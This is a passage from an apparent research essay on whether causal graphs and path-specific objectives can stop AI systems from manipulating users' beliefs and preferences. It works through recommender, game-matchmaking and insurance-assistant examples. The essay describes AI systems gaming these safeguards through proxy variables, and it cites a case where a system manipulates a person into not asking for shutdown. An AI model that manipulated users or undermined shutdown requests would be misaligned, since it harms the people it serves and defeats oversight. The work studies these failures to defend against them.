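| Reduction in risk from the vaccine | 15 points | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| Value of the vaccination | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Value of the mask | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Does she wear the mask? | yes | no | yes |

Setting Miriam's preference for the vaccination to 7.5 therefore has no single effect on whether she wears a mask. It does have a single effect on whether she gets vaccinated, because in every column she gets vaccinated if an appointment is 5 units of trouble for her. As with cholesterol, the same preference can be a good variable for predicting one action but a poor one for another.

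The usual remedy is to replace the total with its parts, which Dong recommends when the ambiguity is serious. The designer would treat the badness of flu as delicate and the effectiveness of the vaccine as robust. But the badness of flu is also partly a total. Miriam may dread it because she expects to lose a week's wages or to infect her grandmother, and a message could change either expectation.

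Bradley and List (2009) explain in *Desire-as-belief revisited* where this process of replacement would end. On the standard theory, how much someone wants an outcome that could come about in several ways depends on how much they want each way, weighted by how likely they think it is. Desire is independent of belief only for an outcome specified in every relevant detail. A preference node free of belief would therefore have to record how much Miriam wants each complete course of events. She has never considered most of these, and no rating she gives an assistant is about just one of them.

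*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) may offer a more practical way to organize the parts. It argues that what people want should follow their beliefs about causes. For example, if you discover that a headache pill does nothing, the value of taking it should no longer depend on whether you have a headache. Vassend defines the value of x given y as the value of having both minus the value of y alone. He proposes that once a variable's direct effects are given, its value should not depend on anything else except its causes. He uses this condition to derive which of a person's evaluations need revision when their causal beliefs change and which carry over.

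A designer could use such a rule as a check. If a message tells Miriam only that the vaccine is useless, she should want the vaccination less but dread flu as much as before. If she dreads flu less, the message did something besides correct a belief about vaccines. But real people may not respond as the rule prescribes. The rule also requires the graph to include every shared effect of its variables. For example, someone might think the value of orange juice is unrelated to their medication until they learn that the two together cause a nasty side effect.

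### Holding a ranking fixed

Everitt and colleagues proposed scoring a recommender by the clicks it would get if the user's opinions had stayed as they were, with everything else the same. But "everything else" needs a definition. Suppose a rectangle measuring 4 cm by 4 cm becomes 1 cm wider. If its height stays the same, its area grows from 16 to 20 square centimetres. If its perimeter stays the same, its height falls to 3 cm and its area shrinks to 15 square centimetres.

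The same question arises in a mobile game whose software chooses opponents for new players and earns reward when they spend money. A new player correctly thinks that a $2 longsword and a $10 flaming mace are equally effective. The software can make them lose to an expert wielding either weapon. Losing to the mace convinces the player that the mace is better, which changes their ranking of the items, R. The loss also starts to teach them how to fight with a mace, which changes their knowledge of the game, K. They then buy the mace. A player who loses to the longsword learns about swords, keeps the original ranking and buys the longsword.

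To stop the software from manipulating players' rankings, the designer scores each match by what the player would have bought with the original R. For the match against the mace, this requires a prediction about a player who has learned to use a mace but still ranks the weapons equally. If losing to the mace always changes both R and K, there is no such player in the data, and two models fit equally well:

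| | Lost to the longsword | Lost to the mace | Lost to the mace, original ranking restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking (R) | equal | mace is better | equal |
| Knowledge (K) | swords | maces | maces |
| Purchase if R decides | longsword, $2 | mace, $10 | longsword, $2 |
| Purchase if K decides | longsword, $2 | mace, $10 | mace, $10 |

If the software learns that R determines the outcome, the safeguard works, because the mace match scores no more than the longsword match. If it learns that K determines the outcome, the mace match still scores $10, and the software still chooses it, as it would without the safeguard. This second model uses K as a stand-in for R, which is accurate for every real player, so no amount of ordinary sales data would count against it.

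The problem disappears if the expensive weapon is a flashy sword instead of a mace. The player then learns from either match that swords are useful, and only the ranking differs. Players who lost to the plain longsword have the right knowledge and the original ranking, so their purchases provide the missing prediction. The safeguard can therefore depend on a detail of the game that has nothing to do with manipulation.

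A large enough game might contain a few players who learn to use the mace without changing their ranking, but they may be unusual. One could be an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The software would then choose everyone's opponents based on how this artist decides what to buy.

In defence of the original proposal, the graphical test never ruled out changes in R as a side effect. But these changes would not be incidental if the software has learned that K decides. It would always pick the opponents who distort players' rankings, exactly as it would if distorting them were its aim.

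### Nodes that the modeller can merge or split

The graph leaves out a direct arrow from the choice of opponent to the player's spending. It should include one, since an opponent who steals a player's equipment also makes them buy replacements. But the number of nodes on a path depends on how much detail the modeller wants, so an arrow without a node on it isn't evidence about the game. A modeller can always split an arrow by inserting a node, or remove the node and join the two arrows, and the model will predict the same sales.

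This freedom is harmless for predicting sales but matters for a path-specific objective. If the modeller leaves K inside the arrow from opponent to spending, K responds to the real match and the software gets credit for the resulting sales. If the modeller merges K with R into a single node called "attitude to weapons", the objective holds both at their original values and the software gets no credit for those sales. Hidden states that a change of coordinates can mix together are similarly ambiguous, but here the designer would have to choose between the two models even with perfect measurements of R and K.

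Dong makes a related point about totals. If X is the sum of X₁ and X₂, a researcher cannot make an intervention on X precise by holding X₁ fixed, because X can then change only through X₂, and the researcher is studying X₂ instead. Likewise, the effect of a player's attitude with the player's knowledge held fixed is the effect of the ranking alone.

The designer could also keep K as a separate node, hold it at its original value too, and do the same for every other variable that might stand in for R. Each step removes another way for the choice of opponent to affect the software's reward, including harmless ones such as helping a player improve. Once all of them are removed, the reward no longer depends on which opponent the software picks, and picking one at random would be simpler.

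### Is wanting something a kind of belief?

The examples so far have treated belief and value as distinct but hard to separate. Some philosophers think that wanting something just is believing that it would be good. If they are right, a message that changes a person's values does so by changing a belief, and a graph with separate variables for belief and value divides a single kind of mental state in two.

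The philosopher David Lewis argued against this view in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988. Lewis defended the position associated with David Hume, on which desires alone move us to act and beliefs tell us how to satisfy them. Bradley and List restate the argument in three steps:

1. If desire is belief, how much someone wants p equals the probability they give to the claim that p would be good.
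2. Learning that p is true should not change how much they want p.
3. It follows that learning p must never change how likely they think it is that p would be good. But some evidence makes this impossible.

Let p be a ban on factory farming. Suppose someone thinks the ban has a 1/2 probability of passing and, independently, a 1/2 probability of being good. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 1/4. A reliable source tells them that the ban will not both pass and be good, which leaves three combinations, each with a probability of 1/3. The ban is good in one of these, so by step 1 they desire it to degree 1/3. If they now hear that the ban has passed, they can be certain it is bad, and their desire for it drops to 0, which contradicts step 2.

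Bradley and List reply that step 2 is implausible in just these cases. Someone who has heard that parliament will not pass a good ban should think worse of a ban when parliament passes it. They also show that desire can be belief without contradiction if a person's beliefs about facts are independent of their beliefs about what is good, so that the probability of any complete description of the world is

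(probability of its facts) × (probability of its standards of value).

Learning a fact then doesn't change the person's beliefs about value. This restores the designer's separation in a different form, with beliefs about value in one node and beliefs about facts in the other. But the separation is clean only because neither kind of belief is evidence about the other. If learning how pigs live also changes what someone thinks is good, the two kinds of belief are correlated, and the designer again has to say which changes count.

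Other philosophers reject or avoid Lewis's conclusion. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that it rests on an assumption that Lewis's own principles show to be false. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out a loophole if what is good depends partly on the judge's state of mind. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests that one could escape the conclusion by adopting causal decision theory or by applying the argument only to ideally rational agents. A designer should therefore not rely on Lewis to prove that belief and value are distinct. Even if he was right, his argument concerns what desire is and doesn't help the designer decide which of Miriam's many desires belong in the node.

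### Changes of attention

Economists and political scientists usually assume that a person's basic preferences are fixed and that new information explains any change in what they choose. On that assumption, a preference node would never change, and nobody would need to protect it. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A model of non-informational preference change*, argue that basic preferences can also change through experience or psychology, without new information. In their model, each option has many features, only some of which motivate the person at a given time. The person's preferences can change when different features motivate them.

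Suppose someone chooses between a beef burger and a bean burger, and gives each a score for taste, price and animal suffering:

| | Taste | Price | Suffering | Total for taste and price | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 6 | −2 | −5 | 4 | −1 |
| Bean | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If only taste and price motivate them, they choose beef. A photograph of a calf then brings suffering to mind, and they choose beans. They already knew how cattle live, so their factual beliefs haven't changed. Their scores haven't changed either. The photograph therefore changed the preference node if that node contains their ranking of burgers, but not if it contains the scores. In the second case, an assistant could earn full credit for steering people's choices by deciding what to remind them of.

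So a third kind of influence doesn't clearly fit the division between belief and value. An assistant can use it without deceiving anyone or changing what they care about most. A good adviser also uses it, for instance by reminding a client of a cost they tend to forget.

### Treating the whole mind as one variable

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll and Dragan, 2022) infers preferences from clicks by assuming a choice model. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the separate preference variable with a person's "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, roughly the one that the best available learning method would infer from a person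 in that state.

Under this definition, whether a person's reward function has changed depends on how good the learning method is, an odd consequence that Carroll and colleagues accept. If the method can't tell hunger from taste, someone who has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want another has a new reward function, whereas under a better method their reward function is unchanged. The researchers think that belief changes generally shouldn't count as reward changes, but they doubt that any method will fully separate the two. They add that modelling beliefs separately would still require a value judgement. For example, a designer might evaluate outcomes by what the person would want if their beliefs were correct, so that the AI gains nothing by deceiving them.

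Using the whole cognitive state avoids having to draw a line through the middle of a person's mind, but it doesn't show which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues make this point with two stories. In one, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants to see more of them. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants the nudges to continue. Both stories have the same rewards:

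| | AI does nothing | AI influences the person |
|---|---|---|
| Reward according to the original state | 10 | −100 |
| Reward according to the influenced state | −100 | 100 |

The actions and their effects on the person's state also match, so the two stories are mathematically identical. If an AI scores each step using the person's state at the time, influencing them for three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and doing nothing earns 30, so it would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and get Diana off the couch. With a path-specific objective that takes inaction as the default, the AI would score every step using the original state and leave them both alone. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but encourage Diana, and no objective based only on the formal structure can do both.

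One could object that the model omits whatever makes the stories different. Perhaps conspiracy theories mislead Bob, while exercise lets Diana act on a wish she already had. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but think it would be very hard in practice to elicit and represent everything relevant. They also compare eight objectives for people whose preferences change. Each can either reward unwanted influence or be so cautious that the AI often does nothing.

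The objection does show the purpose a separate preference node would serve. If a designer could record that Bob's beliefs had become false while Diana's had not, the designer would have a reason to treat Bob and Diana differently. But that reason comes from the designer's view that false beliefs are a bad basis for preferences, and the graph would have the same arrows without that view.

### When the concept is in dispute

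Dong distinguishes variables that mix several known parts from variables, such as race, whose parts people disagree about. On some accounts, a person's race consists of biological characteristics, and on others it also includes upbringing or ancestry. Researchers who imagine changing only someone's race are therefore imagining different changes, and knowing more about genes or society would not by itself make them agree. Dong concludes that researchers should generally avoid using race as a cause unless they can make the concept precise. He warns that a precise version may no longer be the concept they wanted to study.

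"Preference" can likewise mean either what someone chooses or what they would choose if they were well informed. De Font-Reaulx mentions a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe it hardly affects their health. If an assistant corrects the mistake and they quit, it has changed their preference in the first sense, but in the second sense it has helped them act on a preference they already had. Researchers could measure the person's beliefs, cravings and behaviour without error and still disagree about whether the assistant changed their preference.

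The boundary between the person and the AI is also uncertain. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that causal diagrams normally need separate nodes for a person's preferences, their beliefs and the AI, and that these may not be cleanly separable. For example, someone who plans every meal with an assistant may have no settled preference for dinner until it suggests something. The question of what they would have wanted without the assistant then has an answer only if the designer specifies what they would have used instead.

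### The case for a rough variable

Preference can still be a useful variable. People often predict one another's behaviour by assuming that others have beliefs and desires. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably values their health. A program given only people's past choices would have trouble reaching that conclusion about someone who had never seen a scorpion. De Font-Reaulx also argues that neuroscience findings strongly support the idea that the brain computes expected values.

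Separating beliefs from values also helps explain mistakes. If Ben picks up a can of anchovies, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. Prior evidence that he hates anchovies makes the second explanation more likely. Unlike a model that records only "Ben chose anchovies", a model with separate variables for beliefs and values can combine that evidence with his choice.

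A variable can also be useful without sharp boundaries. Dong gives the example of biodiversity. Two habitats with the same number of species may differ in stability because their species interact differently. Changing biodiversity therefore has no single effect on stability across all habitats, but it may have a reasonably definite effect among habitats whose species interact in similar ways. Scientists often accept some ambiguity because coarse variables are easier to measure and cover more cases.

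Conflicting experimental results don't always mean that a variable is ill-defined. Reducing obesity through exercise may affect mortality differently from reducing it through diet, and some epidemiologists conclude that obesity is not a suitable cause to study. Dong replies that exercise may have other benefits, which would make it a fat-handed intervention on a well-defined variable. Similarly, if two messages change a preference by the same amount but affect behaviour differently, the preference may still be a single variable, and the messages may differ in their side effects.

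The test that works for cholesterol could help a designer find preferences that are definite enough. The designer would take people who want the flu vaccination equally and check whether their opinion of how bad flu is still helps predict what they do. If it helps predict whether they wear masks but not whether they turn up for the vaccination, that is some evidence that the preference is a suitable variable for appointments but not for masks. The opinion might predict mask-wearing for another reason, though, such as anxious people both thinking worse of flu and wearing masks for other reasons. The test also works only for the parts of a preference that someone has thought to measure.

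A scientist can use a rough variable only in conditions where it works well, but an AI designer has less control, because training rewards the AI for finding conditions where it doesn't. Suppose an objective holds Miriam's desire for the vaccination at 15 and treats everything else about her as robust. An assistant could persuade her that flu is only half as bad as she thought but that the vaccine prevents twice as much of it. The vaccination would still be worth 0.3 × 50 = 15 to her, so the preference node would not change. But the mask would now be worth 5 instead of 10, and she would stop wearing it. If the assistant received more reward when people went without masks, the objective would count all of the extra reward.

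## Would a capable AI learn the right graph by itself?

An AI that deals with people very well presumably knows what influences them, so a designer might train a capable model first and work out the causal graph from its behaviour. A theorem partly supports this approach, but its conditions leave out most of what a designer needs to know about people. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The paper suggests that such agents could supply the models that causal definitions of manipulation and incentives require. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar suggestion and lists the work of Farquhar and colleagues among the proposals that need such a model.

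### Reading a graph from an agent's choices

The theorem concerns a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility. An experimenter changes the environment through local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value, for instance by fixing or flipping it. The experimenter can also apply one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q, or hide some of the agent's observations. The agent learns which change was made and responds with a policy. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible in the changed environment.

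If regret is zero under all these changes, the agent's policies determine the graph over the variables that directly or indirectly affect utility, along with all their probabilities. If regret is at most δ, the policies determine an approximate model that may miss weak arrows, and its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The theorem excludes tasks where the same policy is best in every environment, and a set of finely tuned environments that has probability zero. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with the causal model can work out a good policy for each change.

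*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments when a hidden variable determines which one works. Suppose patients have either a bacterial or a viral infection, and an AI gets a reward of 1 for each patient it gives the right drug. A researcher wants to know whether vaccination against the virus affects which infection patients have. The numbers below come from an abstract example in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025).

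1. The researcher describes a population in which everyone is vaccinated. The AI prescribes the antibiotic.
2. The researcher then supposes that a growing share of these patients, whom the AI cannot pick out, have the viral infection forced on them. The AI switches to the antiviral when this share reaches 2/7.
3. At the switch, both drugs must be equally good, so half of all patients have the bacterial infection. They all belong to the 5/7 whose infections nobody has altered, so the bacterial share among vaccinated patients is (1/2) / (5/7) = 70%.
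4. In a population with no vaccination, the AI starts with the antiviral and switches to the antibiotic when the researcher forces the bacterial infection on 4/9 of patients. The viral share is therefore (1/2) / (5/9) = 90%, and the bacterial share is 10%.

Imposing vaccination raises the bacterial share from 10% to 70%, so the graph has an arrow from vaccination to infection. If the two were only correlated, both populations would have the same bacterial share. The researcher can learn this from the AI's prescriptions without examining any patients. In simulations, Richens and Everitt recovered graphs over two hidden variables this way.

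Step 3 assumes we know that the AI values both cures equally. If it valued curing a viral infection twice as much, the same switch would mean that 93% of vaccinated patients had the bacterial infection. This is the flood-policy problem again. A designer knows which reward the AI was trained on, but Levine points out that a trained agent often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially when conditions differ from training.

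### When the agent changes the person

The original theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect any environment variable that affects utility. This excludes manipulation, because an AI that gains reward by changing someone's preferences acts through such a variable. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, writes that the assumption restricts the result to a very limited set of tasks. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove without this assumption that agents that can adapt must have learned the causal model.

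This extension still requires prior knowledge. Ceriscioli and Mohan's workshop paper *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* gives an algorithm for recovering the graph and lists its assumptions. The analyst must already know which variables the decision directly affects, what else directly affects those variables, and all the arrows among them. The analyst must also know how likely each value of the affected variables is, given their causes. These assumptions are mild in one of the paper's examples, an AI that controls a lawn sprinkler, because anyone can find out how a sprinkler wets grass.

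For a chatbot, the assumption is much stronger. If its message may directly affect both a belief and a preference, and users' ratings depend on the preference, the analyst has to specify in advance whether the message affects the preference directly and whether the belief affects the preference. These arrows distinguish the chain, the fork and the reverse chain, the three models that fitted the same experiment on attitudes to animals. The algorithm can recover arrows further from the message, such as those from a person's upbringing to their temperament, if these matter for the ratings, but it has to be given the arrows that the designer of a path-specific objective most needs.

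### An agent that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that stays in one environment but can pursue many goals there. Each goal may require a sequence of up to n steps, and for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its policy determines the probability P of moving from any state to any other after a given action, with an error of at most

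√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two incompatible goals. For example, an assistant that sends exercise reminders might have to choose between the user exercising after at most 20 of the next 50 reminders and the user exercising after more than 20. Its choice shows which goal it can more easily achieve, and varying the number 20 reveals how likely the user is to exercise after a reminder.

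If P is one half and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of 201 steps. For an agent that succeeds half as often as an optimal one, the error is at most 0.14 at 51 steps. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though these agents failed completely at some goals.

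These results assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and that the transition probabilities never change. People do not fit these assumptions well, because they cannot easily unlearn what they have learned. The follow-up also does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues construct a short-sighted agent that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so observers cannot infer them from its behaviour. A designer who trains short-sighted agents to prevent manipulation therefore cannot rely on them to supply a model. The agents that must contain one can also plan far enough ahead to benefit from changing people.

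Even a perfect agent of this kind need not know whether beliefs affect preferences. Richens and colleagues consider a state with two variables, X and Y, where X affects Y within the same time step. Almost any set of transition probabilities is also compatible with Y affecting X, and the agent can plan perfectly from these probabilities alone. An assistant could therefore know exactly how each message changes the combination of a user's belief and preference, and achieve any goal involving them, without knowing which affects the other. It would need to know this only if it had to adapt to changes in the environment itself.

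### Someone has to list the variables

Richens and Everitt assume that the analyst knows the set of variables, and they describe every intervention in terms of that set. To find out whether an arrow runs from belief to preference, the analyst has to ask the AI what it would do if everyone's belief took a certain value. If the analyst's list had the single variable "attitude" in place of belief and preference, the method would return a graph with attitude in it.

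The follow-up theorem does not show that a capable AI would also find the right variables, because it covers only environments that the agent observes in full, which excludes other people's minds. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden environments, but notes that optimal agents in such environments may not need the true probabilities. For example, if every state looks the same to the agent, its best policy does not depend on how one state leads to another.

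*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that when the state is hidden, an agent that does well on average at betting on future observations must remember whatever distinguishes histories that call for opposite, confident bets. If two agents do nearly perfectly on the same bets and remember no more than they need to, it must be possible to translate each agent's memory exactly into the other's. But an exact translation of the whole state is not enough to determine path-specific scores, because the parallel and relay models of a person who receives messages are also exact translations of each other, yet they give different scores.

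Levine describes research on stronger conditions, called natural latents, under which two models that make the same predictions must have corresponding hidden variables. If human preference met such conditions, an AI and a designer who both predicted people well would have to share the concept of preference. Whether preference meets them depends on what people are like, and we cannot infer it from the AI's competence.

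Experiments give some idea of how hard it is to learn the variables. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models that have the correct causal structure built in with models that do not. It reports that both kinds did equally well under new conditions when they could observe everything, but that the built-in structure limited errors when part of the environment was hidden. It also concludes that learning robust causal representations from correlated, low-level sensors is practically intractable when interventions are scarce. Clicks and typed messages are similarly low-level records of a person, and a platform has few ways to intervene on what produces them.

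### Counterfactuals that no reward depends on

Causal theorists sort questions into three levels. In the flood example, a first-level question is whether people who saw the message bought the policy more often. A second-level question is how many people would buy it if the assistant sent them the message. A third-level question is whether a particular person who saw the message and bought the policy would have done so without it. We can answer first-level questions by observation and second-level questions by experiment, but neither is generally enough for the third level, which compares what happened with something that didn't happen.

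Richens and Everitt compare their theorem with the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, which states that complete answers at the first level almost never determine all the answers at the second. They show that an agent's optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions do determine all the answers at the second level. Nayebi proves that this result does not generally extend to the third level. Even if an agent's behaviour reveals the exact effect of every action, it does not reveal how the outcomes of different actions would be related for the same person.

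In the earlier example where a coin toss decides each user's social circle, two models agree on every experiment but give the new action different path-specific scores. Whatever ordinary reward an AI receives, the same policy is best in both models, so training never favours an AI that has the right one. Training the AI on the path-specific score would make the difference matter, but someone would already need to know which model is right to compute that score.

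Nayebi notes an exception when the present state and the action fully determine the next state. In that case, the effects of actions also determine the counterfactuals. People are not that predictable, but a more capable AI may predict their responses more accurately from their history. This would narrow the range of possible scores, as richer user records do.

### Interventions that nobody can make

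The theorem also requires the agent to have low regret under interventions on every environment variable. For a person, these include changing a belief without changing a preference, or the reverse. A designer could describe such a change to an AI and ask what it would do, as the researcher did with the vaccinated patients. But to check the answer, someone would have to change people's minds in exactly that way. Without that check, the designer can't be sure that regret is low, and so has no guarantee that the answers reflect how people work.

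Richens and Everitt say that their theorem does not guarantee that training will produce such an agent. They write that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data do not identify that model. The theorem therefore implies that limits on causal discovery also limit what an AI can do.

An AI might learn from unlimited experiments on the message about farm animals, whose results fit the chain and the fork equally well. It then has to serve someone who never saw the message. This person's belief and preference were both 0, but their belief has since risen to 1 for another reason. Their preference also rises to 1 in the chain but stays at 0 in the fork. The AI can show them a page that suits either preference, and it gets a reward of 1 if the page matches. If it always shows the same page, it gets nothing in one of the two cases, whereas tossing a coin gets it 1/2 on average in both.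 No AI can do better in the worst case, however capable it is, because its training data are the same whichever graph is right.

An AI that could handle both cases would therefore need evidence from somewhere else. It might have learned part of the graph by coping with a smaller range of changes, as Richens and Everitt expect. But success at some tasks is weak evidence about the rest of an AI's model. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent is competent at only some goals, its behaviour is also consistent with a model that gets particular transitions wrong. For example, an assistant's skill at selling flood insurance would not show that it was right about how people respond when only their beliefs change.

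### Language models as stand-ins for people

Language models have evidence that an AI trained only on clicks lacks, because their training text includes people's accounts of why they changed their minds and reports of psychology experiments. This matters because more data of the same kind often cannot rule out a hidden common cause. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) points out that ruling one out takes either expert knowledge about which explanations are plausible or a different kind of data, such as an experiment.

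Human writing contains both, so a language model might predict whether a story about a ruined family would change people's values about as well as a psychologist could. It would also inherit the gaps in psychologists' knowledge. Psychologists have the same trouble changing one mental state at a time. Lange and Kording also note that people will wrongly attribute causes to get a workable account of events. A model that learns from such accounts may reproduce an explanation because it is common, even if it is wrong.

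A simulated person can be put in conditions that no real person can be in. A designer could instruct a simulated user, like those in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, to adopt the belief produced by a flood message but keep their old values, and then see whether they still buy the policy. This would give an estimate of the nested counterfactual, but the estimate could be wrong even if the simulation accurately predicted real purchases.

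Three simulators of the flood example illustrate why:

| What the simulator stores after the message | Predicted bets | Purchase with the old values restored |
|---|---|---|
| Belief of 0.2, money worth the same in a flood | all correct | yes |
| Belief of 0.1, money worth 2.25 times as much in a flood | all correct | no |
| Only the terms on which the person will bet | all correct | undefined |

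The third simulator has no separate belief or value to restore, and this would not worsen its fit to the data. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. If the tests consist only of bets, an agent that remembers only what it needs would resemble the third simulator.

Predicting text is a more varied task than predicting clicks. To predict what people write, a language model has to distinguish someone who calls a flood unlikely but ruinous from someone who calls it likely but bearable. Training therefore favors representing reported beliefs separately from reported values, which is an advantage. But those reports have the same weaknesses as answers to direct questions.

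Lange and Kording think that researchers studying domains as complex as everyday life should put less emphasis on guarantees of identifiability and aim for models that are good enough to act on. This is sensible advice for forecasting how customers will respond to a message. A model used to train an AI has to meet a higher standard, because the AI gains reward from any error that raises its score.

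### Looking for beliefs and desires inside a model

If behaviour does not reveal which simulator a designer has, the designer could examine the simulator's internal workings. Richens and Everitt discuss an encouraging precedent. In 2022, Li and colleagues studied a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside its training data.

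In a similar experiment on a simulated person, a researcher would look for one pattern of activity that represents what the person believes and another that represents what they want, then alter the belief and see whether the desire changed. This would be a far cleaner intervention than is possible on a real person, provided that the two patterns did represent the belief and the desire.

Richens and colleagues explain why that is hard to establish. Researchers often find such patterns by training a probe, a small program that reads a chosen quantity from the network's activity. Because the probe also learns from examples, it can be unclear whether the model of the world is in the network, the probe or both. The rules of Othello determine the correct label for every square, but to label beliefs and desires, someone has to decide whether a character who stops dreading flu has changed their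 mind about its effects or come to care less about them. A probe trained on these labels might only reproduce the labeller's way of separating beliefs from desires.

They also warn that using such alterations to prove that a network has a world model can be circular. Expecting the network to respond consistently to altered representations is close to assuming it already has a causal model. Even if an altered belief did change a simulated person's desires, this would show how the network represents people, and that representation could still be wrong.

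An AI's model of people can be worth knowing even if it is wrong. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own world model, their method recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. Ceriscioli suggests asking which parts of the environment an agent considers safe to manipulate in pursuit of its goals. Applied to the insurance assistant, such methods might reveal that it expects a sad story to sell policies by changing what money is worth to people. The designer would then have a reason to stop it from telling the story, even without knowing whether the story really works that way.

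## What does a wrong graph cost, and can a designer avoid choosing one?

If neither data nor a capable AI reliably supplies the causal graph, the designer has to draw it and may get it wrong. How much harm a mistake does depends partly on what the right graph would have achieved. Farquhar and colleagues tested the right graph in a simulated recommender, where they could write it down because a program generated the users.

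### A recommender with the right graph

The simulation, adapted from one by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type's preferences are its probabilities of clicking on each type of article. A small neural network takes the user's type as input, picks an article and receives a reward of 1 if the user clicks. Users become slightly more interested in whatever they are shown, and those who click become more likely to return, which the simulation records as loyalty. A population of these networks trains for 2,000 steps, and every ten steps copies of the best performers replace the worst. This favours manipulation, because a network with more predictable users gets more clicks and is more likely to be copied.

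Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and changed the score used to choose which networks to copy. One version calculated the score with the users' starting preferences. Another used the preferences they would have had after random recommendations, and a third assumed that each user's favourite topic became slightly more attractive at every step. Over 100 runs, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the random-recommendation version slightly ahead. The paper plots the drift but does not quantify the reduction. Accuracy was not meaningfully worse, and loyalty, which the researchers had classed as robust, changed about as much as before.

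Preferences still drifted, even when the recommender picked articles at random. Users in this simulation come to like what they see, so any recommendation changes their preferences. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it keeps showing each user the same topic. A rival method, which moved the networks to different users at every step, slowed both learning and drift at first. It eventually made the networks more accurate, and drift increased.

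The remaining drift arises because the users' preferences are unstable and even accidental influence changes them, not because the graph is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues explain stability with an analogy to computer security. Making people type a project's name before they delete it prevents accidents but does not stop an intruder, whereas a secret password helps with both. A path-specific objective protects only against deliberate influence, which corresponds to the intruder.

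Accidental influence can also be systematic. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising. A recommender that looks only for interesting content will radicalise this user, although it gains nothing from the change. Carroll and colleagues therefore use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive to influence someone if every policy that is best for the objective changes the person differently from how inaction would, even as a side effect.

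*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an example in which the side effect is manipulation itself. A person may want an AI system to shut down, and the system can manipulate them into not asking. A path-specific objective excludes whatever the system gains by influencing the request. But manipulating the person also brings a small reward by another route, so the system still manipulates them and then obeys whatever they say. The person's average utility is −1/4, worse than if the system had shut down.

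Farquhar and colleagues say stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that calculates a reward. Designers cannot isolate a user in that way. If they see preferences drifting in a deployed recommender, the explanation could be a wrong graph or an unstable user, and the drift alone does not show which.

### What each mistake rewards

The flood policy gives an idea of how much the graph matters. As before, the customer starts with a belief of 0.1 and values money equally in both cases, and the assistant earns 1 for a sale. Three messages could sell the policy, and all three change the customer's bets in exactly the same way.

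| | Honest warning | False scare | Appeal to dread |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk of a flood | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Belief after the message | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Worth of a unit in a flood, and otherwise | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 8/9 |
| Value of the policy at the true risk and old values | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| **Score if the designer:** | | | |
| blocks values | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| blocks values and beliefs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
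| uses old values and accurate beliefs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| blocks values, but files dread under belief | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blocks beliefs, having mistaken them for values | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Even if the graph is right, blocking only values rewards the false scare as much as the honest warning, because the objective does not depend on whether a belief is true. Blocking beliefs as well removes the reward for both.

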